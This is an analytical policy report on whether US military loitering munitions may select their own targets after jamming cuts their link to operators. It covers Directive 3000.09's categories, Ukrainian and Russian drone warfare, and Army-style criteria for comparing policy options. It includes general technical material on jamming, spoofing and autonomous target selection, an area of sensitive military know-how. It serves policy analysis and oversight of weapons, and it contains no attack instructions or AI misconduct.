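# Policy options for US military autonomous weapons in contested environments, and how to evaluate them

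## US autonomous weapons and the problem of lost communications

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition appears in the department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect in January 2023 and replaced a version from November 2012.

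The operator of an ordinary armed drone watches its video feed, picks a target and sends the command to strike, all of which requires a working connection. In a contested environment, where an enemy jams, spoofs or attacks communications, navigation and sensors, that connection often fails. A drone that loses its link before anyone has picked a target can turn back, circle, crash or pick a target itself. The United States has to decide whether its weapons may ever pick their own targets after losing contact, and within what limits.

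### Three categories of weapon

The Pentagon classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. A weapon that flies itself, tracks several objects at once and times its own shot is not autonomous under the Pentagon's definition as long as an operator decides what to attack.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The standard example is the "fire and forget" missile, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, puts in this category. Nobody steers the missile after launch, but a person chose its target. The Pentagon counts it as semi-autonomous only if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, finds only the targets they selected.

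A specific target group is a particular, discrete set of targets, such as one formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 Just Security analysis, describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one, and if the enemy has jammed the link, the commander cannot tell the swarm whether to proceed.

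An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The typical case is a missile-defense system guarding a ship or a base. Incoming missiles may arrive too fast, or too many at a time, for a person to approve each shot, so the system selects targets and fires while an operator watches. The Pentagon requires top officials to approve other autonomous weapons, but it exempts these defenses from that senior review when they fire at equipment and not at people.

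The remaining autonomous weapons operate without that supervision. Israel's Harpy drone is the clearest example, because its manufacturer openly calls it autonomous. As Gregory Allen explains in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), the Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours, searching for radar emissions that match a stored library. When it finds a match, it homes in on the source and attacks. It has been able to do this since the early 1990s, long before modern machine learning, and the Pentagon's definitions do not mention artificial intelligence.

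Academics and journalists more often talk about a decision "loop." In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must act before the weapon engages, which roughly matches the semi-autonomous category. In a human-on-the-loop system, the weapon can engage on its own but a person can intervene, which roughly matches the operator-supervised category. Weapons like the Harpy are "out of the loop." These terms can mislead, because a fire-and-forget missile counts as "in the loop" even though the person who launched it may have no way to call it back.

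### Why the same drone can fall into different categories

The Altius, a drone made by the US defense company Anduril, shows that hardware alone does little to determine how autonomous a weapon is. Its armed versions are loitering munitions, which fly over an area until they find a target and then destroy themselves in hitting it. According to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*, Anduril introduced them as autonomous in October 2022 and claimed that one operator could control several and that the Altius had already demonstrated target recognition and coordinated strikes.

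The Altius has capabilities that could plausibly make it an autonomous weapon. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", which would make it operator-supervised. According to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort once the drone finds a possible target, so the drone is semi-autonomous when used that way.

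The Pentagon's wording supports this reading up to a point, since it defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. But if the Pentagon intends a drone to select targets on its own in even one mode, it treats the drone as autonomous for approval purposes, even if crews normally leave that mode off. Commanders also may not modify or use a weapon in a way that takes it outside its approved category.

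The armed Altius-700M has a range of about 290 km, and the US Army plans to use it at the division level (Roaten, 2026, *US Army to fire armed LRPF from BlackHawk for Project Convergence*). If the operator has to approve an attack by radio and the link fails in flight, the drone can no longer work as a semi-autonomous weapon against a target nobody has selected yet. It must either abandon the attack or continue as an autonomous weapon.

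### How jamming and spoofing break remote control

A remotely operated drone typically relies on radio to receive commands from the operator, send back video, and pick up the navigation satellite signals it uses to work out its position. Jamming means transmitting on the same frequencies so strongly that the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. Spoofing means transmitting a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as real. A drone that receives false satellite signals can fly steadily to the wrong place with no sign of a fault.

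Whether jamming works depends on how strong the two signals are when they reach the receiver. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so for similar antennas the ratio of jamming to genuine signal at the drone is

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the operator, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the drone. Suppose a drone is 10 km from its operator and 1 km from a jammer of equal power. The jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger. The arithmetic also gets worse as the attack goes on, because the drone flies away from its operator and, usually, toward the jammer. Radios that hop between frequencies or spread their signal can tolerate a good deal of this, but not an unlimited amount.

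The functions tend to fail in a rough order, though terrain and equipment can change it.

1. Satellite navigation usually goes first. Its signals come from some 20,000 km up and are very faint on arrival, so a modest jammer can drown them out over a wide area. The drone can fall back on gyroscopes and accelerometers, which need no outside signal, but their errors add up over the flight.
2. The command link goes next. Its receiver is on the drone, close to the jammer, and once it fails the operator can no longer steer, approve a strike or call one off.
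3. Video often lasts longer, because its receiver sits with the operator, farther from the jammer. It tends to fail when the drone drops low for its attack and hills or buildings block the line of sight. At that point nobody can see what the drone is about to hit.

A drone that loses communications still has its onboard autopilot, camera and computer, so engineers have moved functions onto the aircraft one at a time. A camera can replace satellite navigation by recognizing terrain. Terminal guidance can lock onto a target the operator has marked and steer the drone to it. Neither function makes the weapon autonomous. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final target groups by hand,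 and the drones could adjust their flight path if the signal dropped.

Those methods work when the link fails after a person has chosen the target. If it fails earlier, only a weapon that selects its own target can finish the mission. Russia appears to have deployed such weapons. In February 2025 it deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous and that reportedly can find and attack targets where radio control is impossible. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India, investigators who examined the wreckage concluded that operators sent the drone toward the station and onboard image recognition then picked the exact target, probably propane tanks. That account rests on Ukrainian officials, drone specialists and forensic work, and Russia has not confirmed it.

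### What jamming has done in Ukraine

Reliable figures on how many drones jamming stops are scarce, and they often come from combatants. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* reports an undated claim by the commander of a Russian anti-drone unit that only 10 of every 100 Ukrainian drones reached their target. He attributed the losses to differences in altitude as well as Russian jamming, because an operator who launches from low ground toward high ground loses contact unless another drone overhead relays the signal. The 90 percent loss rate is therefore one side's boast about one sector. It is probably old, and the share of losses caused by jamming is unknown.

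Ukraine and Russia have both turned to drones that carry commands and video through a thin optical fiber, which leaves no radio link to jam. In April 2026, StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the share of drones using fiber at 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia. That same month, Ukraine's defense ministry reported that in under four months it had delivered 92 percent as many fiber-optic drones as in all of the previous year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That is more than two and a half times the earlier pace. Many Russian drones now use either fiber or mesh radio, in which drones resist jamming by relaying signals for one another. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* traces this change directly to the success of Ukrainian jamming. Russia has also begun fitting some of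 its long-range Shahed attack drones with jammers to cut off Ukrainian interceptors.

Fiber-optic guidance is the strongest argument against the idea that jamming forces militaries into autonomy, because it keeps a person in control and gives them a clear picture until the end of the flight. The Pentagon exempts munitions that an operator guides manually by wire from Directive 3000.09, and a hand-flown fiber drone would arguably qualify. But the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, puts the range of fiber-optic drones at a little over 30 km, about a tenth of the Altius-700M's. Over longer distances, the choice is between a radio link that might survive jamming, a target that somebody selected before launch, and a weapon that selects its own target.

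### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive deliberately leaves this phrase undefined. In a 2016 statement, the US Mission to the United Nations explained that the right level depends on the weapon's environment. A crew defending a ship from a salvo of missiles has seconds to decide, while a staff planning a strike on a fixed radar may have days, so one fixed rule would not suit both.

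The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the required judgment as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon. This does not require manual control. A person can assess the area and decide to launch, and the weapon can then operate autonomously. If the necessary judgment can take place before launch, a weapon that later loses its communications link has not breached the standard for that reason alone. Campaigners who want "meaningful human control" object to this, though their phrase has no agreed definition either.

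US policy therefore neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Some military officers have misstated this. In February 2021 an army colonel responsible for requirements at the counter-drone office said that policy obliged a person to authorize every engagement. Two months later a four-star general said much the same about lethal attacks on people. Allen, writing for CSIS, corrected both and noted that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, the United States does not prohibit these weapons.

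Official statements add to the confusion because they describe practice but sound like rules. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Yet in April the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine, the manual for deciding what to attack, to envision AI that starts actions while people monitor it. The revision also raises the possibility that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, according to the Bloomberg report, which NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The official's statement and the revision do not strictly contradict each other, because the Pentagon can choose to keep a person in the loop today and change its mind later without breaking any rule. It has neither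 announced that it fields an offensive weapon that selects its own targets nor ruled out doing so.

### Who can change the rules

The president can order a change to Directive 3000.09 at any time. On June 5, 2026, Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's alternative title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. The memorandum is mostly about adopting AI faster, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It does not specify how the directive should change. The deadline passed on September 3, and by early December there was no public report of a new version.

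The Pentagon can also act alone. Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy, and the deputy secretary of defense signed the 2023 version without a vote in Congress. The department also makes policy through less visible documents, such as the new targeting doctrine, which it approved without an announcement. It can use contracts as well, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes how the Pentagon retaliated after the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons.

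Congress can write rules that neither a president nor a defense secretary can cancel by memorandum. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put such rules into its draft of the annual defense authorization bill. The draft would write the human-judgment standard and the existing review into law, set up a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also require that weapons allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or terminate, the Arms Control Association reported. Depending on the final wording, a weapon that has lost contact with its operator could have difficulty meeting that requirement. As of mid-November the two chambers had not yet negotiated a final bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain, with Democrats about to take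 control of both chambers.

States can also bind themselves by treaty. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations agreement that restricts certain weapons. In September 2026 its members agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, and a review conference on November 16–20 had the next steps on its agenda. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those designed to target people. States have disagreed about whether they need a new agreement, since the existing laws of war already apply. A treaty would bind the United States only if it joined, which normally requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

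Between them, these bodies have five broad policies to choose from, some of which they could combine:

- Keep the present senior review, or loosen it so that fewer weapons need approval or approval comes faster.
- Require a person to choose every target, with a lost-link rule that stops a weapon from starting a new attack on its own.
- Allow bounded autonomy when communications fail, so that a weapon may select targets only within set limits of area, time and target type.
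- Require stronger testing before the military fields a weapon, and closer monitoring afterward.
- Prohibit some autonomous weapons outright, such as those designed to target people.

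## Defining the decision and choosing the criteria

Two staff officers comparing these five policies will disagree about almost every option if one pictures a missile battery on a destroyer and the other pictures a drone hunting trucks far behind enemy lines, and neither may notice why. Army staffs guard against this by writing down the problem, then the criteria, before they draw up solutions. A chapter of the U.S. Army field manual *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) describes this method. *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since superseded that chapter, but Army planners still use the same screening tests.

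The method suits problems where people broadly agree on the goal but disagree about how to reach it. When leaders disagree about the goal itself, Army planners use a different approach, called design methodology, to work out what the problem is. Autonomous weapons policy is partly this second kind of problem, because some opponents object to a machine deciding to kill, regardless of the results, and a scoring table cannot settle that dispute. A staff can still make useful progress by narrowing the question until most of the remaining disagreement is about consequences.

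### Writing the decision down

A usable statement of the decision might read:

> When revising Directive 3000.09, should the Secretary of War allow loitering munitions with a range of more than 50 km to select and attack military vehicles and radars after losing contact with their operators? The permission would apply from 2027 to 2031, and the baseline for comparison is the rules and practice of December 2026.

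The available options depend on who is deciding. A defense secretary can rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons but cannot ratify a treaty. Congress can set a standard in law but is poorly placed to choose the search area for one model of drone. Coons and Reed (2026), both Democratic senators, set out a legislator's version of the choice in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*. Their bill would sort weapons into two risk tiers and require more human oversight in the riskier one. It would also require a manual override until the AI is about as reliable as a crewed system.

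The choice of which weapons to cover matters as much. The Department of Defense's directive excludes mines, unguided munitions and cyber weapons, so staff revising it can leave them out too. Staff preparing for treaty talks cannot assume that other governments will exclude the same weapons. It also helps to consider ship defenses separately from weapons that search for targets, since the Pentagon need not write one rule for both.

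The staff then has to describe the scenarios in enough detail that two people would score them alike:

- **Link intact.** The operator sees video and can approve or stop an attack throughout the flight.
- **Link intermittent.** Contact comes and goes, perhaps for a few seconds each minute. The staff has to state whether an approval sent during one window still holds when the link drops again.
- **Link cut.** Contact ends and does not return. The staff has to state whether this happens before or after a person selects the target. If it happens afterward, a weapon that keeps tracking the chosen target is semi-autonomous, and most of the options treat it the same way.

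The mix of scenarios can change the result even when nobody disputes how the weapons perform. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone which needs a person to choose its target completes 70 of 100 missions when the link is intermittent and 10 of 100 when it is cut. A drone with bounded autonomy completes 75 and 50 under the same conditions. If four in five jammed missions have an intermittent link and the rest have a cut link, the drones complete 58 and 70 missions per 100, a gap of 12. If the proportions are reversed, they complete 22 and 55, a gap of 33. Someone who wants a particular answer could therefore strongly influence the result by choosing the mix.

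That mix is an assumption, and Army staffs accept an assumption only if it is likely to be true and the analysis cannot proceed without it. The Russian commander's claim that nine in ten Ukrainian drones failed does not meet the first condition for a future American campaign. Reporting results for a range of mixes would be more honest than using a single figure from one front.

The choice of evaluation period also affects which options look best. A two-year period favors whatever reaches units soonest, while stricter testing needs longer to show results. Coons and Reed would have the Pentagon report to Congress every year through 2037. That period suits a law better than a directive that the White House wants reviewed annually.

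The baseline needs the most care, because the rules already allow offensive weapons that select their own targets, with senior approval, but the Pentagon has not announced any. Bounded autonomy would be a modest change in who approves what compared with the rules, but it would introduce a new kind of weapon compared with current practice. The statement above names both baselines, and the staff should report how the policy differs from each.

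### Screening the options

A screening criterion is a pass-or-fail test that an option must meet before anyone compares it with the others. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, lists the five in Army doctrine: suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete. Joint planners, who work across the services, use "adequate" instead of "suitable". Marine officers also learn to apply these five tests before any criteria the commander adds (Marine Corps University, *5-13 Pos Eval Criteria*). Planners wrote the tests for battle plans, so each needs some adapting before it can be used to judge a rule.

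A plan is **suitable** if it solves the problem and is legal and ethical. A rule must settle what a weapon does when nobody can communicate with it. A policy that only changes which official signs the approval may improve the process but still leave that decision to each weapon's designers. Such a policy is suitable only if the staff can show what weapons approved under it would do.

A plan is **feasible** if it fits the available resources. A rule also needs resources, such as test ranges with realistic jamming, trained evaluators, and people to watch the video if someone must approve every strike. A requirement to retest a drone after every software update would not be feasible if updates came faster than the ranges could retest the drones.

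An option is **acceptable** if its gain is worth the cost and risk. This test overlaps with the later scoring unless the staff limits it to a ceiling, such as a maximum rate of unintended engagements. The staff then rejects any option above the ceiling, and the scoring accounts for how far below it the others fall.

Options have to be **distinguishable**, meaning that they differ in substance. For rules, a practical check is whether the weapon would behave differently, or reach units at a different time, in at least one scenario. Requiring a person to choose every target and allowing bounded autonomy may look the same while the communications link is intact and differ only when it fails. Stronger testing works better as part of a package than as a separate option, because the Pentagon could add it to almost any of the others. Brender, a retired Army major who has taught the planning process,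 complains that staffs often build the plan their commander already wants and add two "throwaways". The equivalent here would be to compare a favored policy with a total ban and total freedom, two options that few serious people propose.

A plan has to be **complete**, covering the problem from start to finish. A rule for lost links should state when a link counts as lost, what the weapon does next, what happens if contact returns during an attack, and who reports the result. A ban on weapons designed to target people is incomplete until someone decides whether it covers a weapon that attacks trucks with drivers inside.

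Compliance with the law of war belongs among these tests, under suitability. The law requires attackers to aim only at military targets, to refrain when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. Compliance should be pass-or-fail, because if a staff scored it on a scale, an option could make up for illegality by destroying more tanks. An option passes if a commander who follows its rule exactly can still obey the law in every scenario. A rule that let a drone attack any truck in a province for nine hours after losing contact would probably fail, since nobody at launch could judge which civilians would be on the roads by then. A rule limited to military radars in a small area for 20 minutes has a much better chance. The test therefore determines both whether bounded autonomy passes and how tight the bounds must be.

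A weapon that passes the legal test can still make mistakes, and those belong in the scoring, under unintended engagements. An intended engagement can also be unlawful. The strike on the Zaporizhzhia gas station may be an example. If the Ukrainian account is right, Russian operators sent the drone there on purpose.

Army staffs also record which options they rejected and which test each one failed. The manual stresses this when the decision-maker wanted the rejected option considered. A written record makes it harder to let a favored policy through the feasibility test on a promise of future test ranges.

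### Writing an evaluation criterion

An evaluation criterion is a measured quality on which the staff compares the options that survive. Under the 2014 manual a well-defined one has five parts, and a full example for this decision could look like this:

- **Short title:** Missions completed under jamming.
- **Definition:** The share of weapons launched that disable a target of the type, and in the area, that the commander ordered, when the link is intermittent or fails before anyone has selected a target. Hits on anything else do not count.
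- **Unit of measure:** Percent of weapons launched.
- **Benchmark:** The rate that the remotely operated weapon now in service achieves in the same jamming trial.
- **Formula:** More is better.

The definition prevents later arguments. Without its last sentence, a drone that struck a civilian truck would get credit for completing its mission. Without the words about selection, staff could fill the trial with cases where the operator had already marked the target, and all the options would look equally good.

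The benchmark is the value that counts as good, and it lets the staff judge each option on its own before ranking them. Every option might improve on the present rules but still fall short of the benchmark, and if so, the staff should tell the decision-maker. The U.S. Army manual lists four ways to set a benchmark: reasoning from experience, a past success, a current example, or the average of the options under study. Averaging is the manual's least preferred method because an average only shows how the options compare with one another. The benchmark in the example above comes from a current example.

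### Five criteria for this decision

Four more criteria join missions completed under jamming. The benchmarks are suggestions, and a staff with better data could replace them.

| Criterion | Unit | Benchmark | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed under jamming | Percent of weapons launched | Present remotely operated weapon in the same trial | More |
| Unintended engagements | Number per 1,000 weapons launched | Crewed weapons on the same kind of mission | Fewer |
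| Accountability | Percent of engagements that investigators can reconstruct and trace to a named person | Strikes that an operator approved by video | More |
| Time to field | Months from the decision until the first unit has the weapon | Schedule under the present rules | Fewer |
| Cost including test capacity | Dollars over the whole period | Present budget plan | Less |

**Unintended engagements** are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This excludes bystanders whose deaths a commander expected and lawfully accepted, so a staff concerned with all civilian deaths needs a wider definition. The choice between counting per launch and per completed mission can change which policy looks safer. Suppose one policy leads to 2 unintended engagements and 200 completed missions for every 1,000 launches, and another leads to 4 and 500. The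 first policy has fewer unintended engagements per launch, but it has 10 per 1,000 completed missions, compared with 8 for the second. Counting by launch is better here because the staff already scores completed missions separately.

The benchmark for this criterion is reliability comparable to that of crewed systems, following Coons and Reed. It is intuitive but hard to apply, because a pilot and a drone may fly different missions against different targets, so a staff would first have to match the missions. The repository of failures and near misses in the Senate committee's draft bill would help only if it also covered weapons that people control.

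**Accountability** is the hardest of the five to measure. Under the directive's ethical principles for AI, personnel remain responsible for what AI does, and its methods and data must be open to audit. Investigators would need to know who authorized the launch, what that person knew, and why the weapon attacked what it did. A loitering munition destroys its own computer when it hits, and if it is jammed, it cannot send its records back first. Much of the evidence must then come from records saved before launch, which are the order, the map of the permitted area and the exact software version. A staff can test accountability by giving investigators the records from an exercise and counting the engagements they can explain.

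Brender would probably leave accountability out of the criteria. He advises planners to use two to four, preferably three, and to avoid anything they cannot count, such as public sentiment. That is sound advice for a brigade with a day to choose between two routes of attack. But a national policy has to last longer, and its makers answer to more people. Leaving accountability out would in effect give it no weight. Counting the engagements that investigators can reconstruct is a fair compromise, though it doesn't show that anyone will be held responsible, only that someone could be.

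**Time to field** starts when the decider signs, because counting from a company's proposal would also measure how quickly the company works. **Cost** should include the drones that turn back or crash when the link fails, along with ranges, jamming equipment and evaluators. Waiting and spending are separate here, so a year's wait for a test range to become available counts under time, and the price of building another range counts under cost.

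### Why "a human in the loop" is missing

The table leaves out a human in the loop, which many people would expect it to include, because that is a means objective rather than a fundamental one. The distinction comes from Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst. Keeney's *Developing Objectives and Attributes* (2007) describes fundamental objectives as the reasons a decision-maker is interested in the decision at all, while a means objective matters for its effect on a fundamental one. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Keeney argues that people usually list their alternatives first and work out what they care about afterward, which is backward because alternatives matter only as ways to serve values.

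Repeatedly asking why something matters separates the criteria from the means of meeting them. Human approval of each strike matters because a person may notice a school bus and prevent an unintended engagement, and because somebody should answer for the attack. Unintended engagements and accountability are already criteria in the table. Approval is one way to improve both, and it works better in some conditions than in others. For example, an operator who approves a strike from a frozen video frame may not prevent any unintended engagements.

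Joint planners use similar words slightly differently. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, ends are objectives, means are military capabilities, and ways are how forces use those capabilities. Operator approval would be a "way" here, and in either usage it is something a commander does to reach a goal.

Whether something is an end also depends on who is deciding. An end in one decision frame can be a means in another, according to a summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*. Reliable operator approval is the end for an engineer designing a control station, but for the Secretary of War it is a means to fewer mistakes and clearer responsibility.

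Some people value human choice of targets for its own sake. They hold that a machine wrongs the person it kills by selecting that person, even if it makes fewer errors than a soldier would. Leaving human choice out of the comparison rejects their view without argument. If the decision-maker shares this view and regards it as absolute, the screening should remove every option that lets a weapon select people. If the decision-maker gives human choice some value but would trade it against other things, it needs its own criterion, which could be defined as the share of attacks on people in which a person chose the target. The staff should score only the moral value of human choice under that criterion, because its effect on errors is already counted elsewhere.

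### How double counting arises

Double counting happens when an analyst scores the same effect under more than one criterion. An article in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, gives a pipeline example. Preventing operating accidents helps save lives, protect the environment and keep the pipeline running, which in turn lowers repair costs and raises revenue. An analyst who scores accidents as well as lives, damage and money counts the same accident several times.

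Counting the same benefit twice can reverse a recommendation. In this invented example, two policies are scored out of 10 on missions, unintended engagements and accountability, with no weights. Requiring a person to choose every target gets 3, 7 and 8, a total of 18, while bounded autonomy gets 8, 6 and 6, a total of 20. Adding a "human in the loop" criterion, on which they score 10 and 3, changes the totals to 28 and 23 and puts the first policy ahead. The new criterion adds no information about either policy, because it counts again the errors the first one prevents and the responsibility it preserves.

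Supporters of autonomy can do the same by adding a row for "resistance to jamming", which repeats missions completed under jamming, or "speed of engagement", which matters mostly because faster weapons complete more missions. Time to field can also be counted twice, though less obviously. If the staff counts all missions completed between 2027 and 2031, an option that arrives late already loses points for the years before it arrives. The staff should therefore either measure missions per weapon launched, as in the table, or count missions over the whole period and drop the row for time.

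Army staffs also avoid adding criteria once analysis has begun. This rule is important here because people are most tempted to add a criterion just after seeing a total score they dislike.

### Escalation and allies

Fixing the list of criteria early risks leaving out important ones. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, report that people working unaided often miss up to half of the objectives they later recognize as important, even in decisions that affect them personally. One remedy is to ask lawyers, drone operators, test engineers and allied liaison officers for separate lists before any of them sees the staff's version. This would probably produce at least two more candidate criteria.

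Escalation risk is the chance that a weapon widens a war or restarts one. A drone that has lost contact cannot be told that a ceasefire has begun, and one that receives false satellite signals may cross a border. In Marine Corps University's training script *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, the commander lists a similar concern, political or international considerations, alongside tempo and friendly casualties. A staff could war-game each option and count the runs in which the other side responds by widening its attacks. Players' reactions are a weak guide to what a real government would do, so the count is better for spotting large differences than small ones. The staff would also have to leave out runs that widened only because a weapon hit the wrong thing, because the unintended engagements criterion already covers those.

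Allied interoperability is the ability of American forces to fight alongside partners. A partner with stricter rules might refuse to let the weapon launch from its territory or decline to supply targeting data. A simple measure is the number of partners in the scenario that would permit the weapon's use. But a refusal also reduces the number of missions completed, so a staff that adds this row should hold allied access constant when it estimates missions, to avoid counting the refusal twice.

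Allied access and escalation risk should both be criteria if the options differ on them in the chosen scenario. Allied access could decide the choice for a campaign that depends on bases in Japan, but hardly affect one that the United States fights from its own ships. If the staff cannot find a defensible measure of escalation risk, it should describe the risk in words beside the table so that the decision-maker still sees it.

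### What an analysis of alternatives adds

When the Pentagon buys major equipment, it compares options through an analysis of alternatives, a formal study of different ways to meet a military need that covers how well each one works, how risky it is and what it costs over its whole life. The U.S. Army War College (2025) chart of the acquisition system puts the phase for this work before Milestone A, the point at which a major program moves on to maturing its technology.

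Several of its practices would improve a comparison of policies. Analysts break the mission into tasks and tie each measure to a task, which exposes criteria that serve no purpose. They treat the existing system as one of the alternatives. They also count costs over decades, including operation, maintenance and disposal. A testing rule can look nearly free in a policy memo, but this accounting would include the ranges and staff it needs every year.

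The tool fits a policy choice badly in other ways. It compares things to buy under fixed rules, but a policy choice changes the rules. One policy covers many weapons, from radar-hunting drones to ship defenses, and an average across them may not describe any of them. The enemy also adapts to the policy, for instance by placing decoys once it learns what a drone may attack without permission. The combat models that analysts use to estimate effectiveness do not measure accountability or allied consent. The tool is also part of the slow purchasing process for major programs, while the Pentagon can buy small drones through faster ones.

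A staff can still use the method on a smaller scale by estimating the five criteria under each policy for two or three real weapons, such as the Altius-700M and a radar-hunting drone like the Harpy. If the best policy for radar-hunting drones differs from the best policy for drones that attack vehicles, the Secretary of War probably needs two rules.

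## Keeping or loosening the present review process

The Secretary of War can keep the present review of autonomous weapons, or loosen it so that fewer weapons need approval or approval comes faster. The baseline for both choices is the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. Trump ordered an update in June 2026 that was due on September 3, but there is still no public sign of it.

Specialists Wood and Hamilton (2026) also described the two-stage review as current in *Winning by the Rules*, almost three weeks after the deadline. A new text could still exist unpublished, as the revised targeting doctrine did from April to June. The White House also ordered a classified annex to the June memorandum, so part of the new guidance may stay secret.

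### Which weapons need approval

Senior review covers every autonomous weapon outside a short list of exemptions. The Department of Defense directive exempts four groups:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle one by one. They may fire only at equipment.
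- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only by firing at equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary purchasing process, testing and legal review. Officials are also supposed to record why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding.

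An approved weapon needs a second review only if it changes enough to fall outside the original approval. Its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures must "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, but the directive doesn't specify how large the difference must be.

### Two approvals and a waiver

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, which for most programs begins once engineers have completed a preliminary design. Three must approve it again before fielding. Any one of the three can stop the weapon at either stage. A working group supports them, with members from the Pentagon's policy, legal, research, purchasing, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff.

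| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and tactics make it possible |
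| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions |
| Correcting faults | The design keeps failures unlikely and limits their effects | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Monitoring | No separate check | A system is in place to spot changes that could cause failures |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

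Before development, the officials also check that the weapon will finish its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for instructions. A weapon with no working link can only break off, so the present rules already set a minimum standard for what it must do when communications fail.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the approving officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the directive's rules on testing, training and legal review. But the deputy secretary can grant one without setting an end date, and nobody has to carry out the missed review later. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws, is titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09".

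### One imagined weapon in the flowchart

Suppose a company offers the Army a loitering munition with a range of 80 km. It resists jamming by navigating with a camera instead of satellite signals. While its data link to the operator works, the operator chooses each target. If the link fails, the munition searches a 5 km by 5 km area for up to 20 minutes and attacks any military radar or armored vehicle it recognizes. If it finds nothing, it crashes in an empty field.

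Under the directive's flowchart, a weapon program can skip senior review and return to the ordinary purchasing process if the answer to any of four questions is yes.

1. Does an earlier approval cover it, or will crews use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? No. The design is new, and the company means it to choose its own targets when the link fails.
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends a base or crewed vehicle by firing at equipment? No. It goes looking for targets, and it does so when nobody can supervise it.
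3. Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way? No, for the same reasons.
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? No, it carries a warhead.

The munition therefore needs both approvals. Officials would probably spend most of the first review on the search box. The box limits the weapon only if the weapon can determine its own position, and camera navigation can give the wrong position over snow or farmland that looks the same for miles. A 3 km error would put more than half of the search outside the approved area. Reviewers would also have to ask about vehicles that look like targets, such as armored ambulances, which armies often build on the same chassis as troop carriers.

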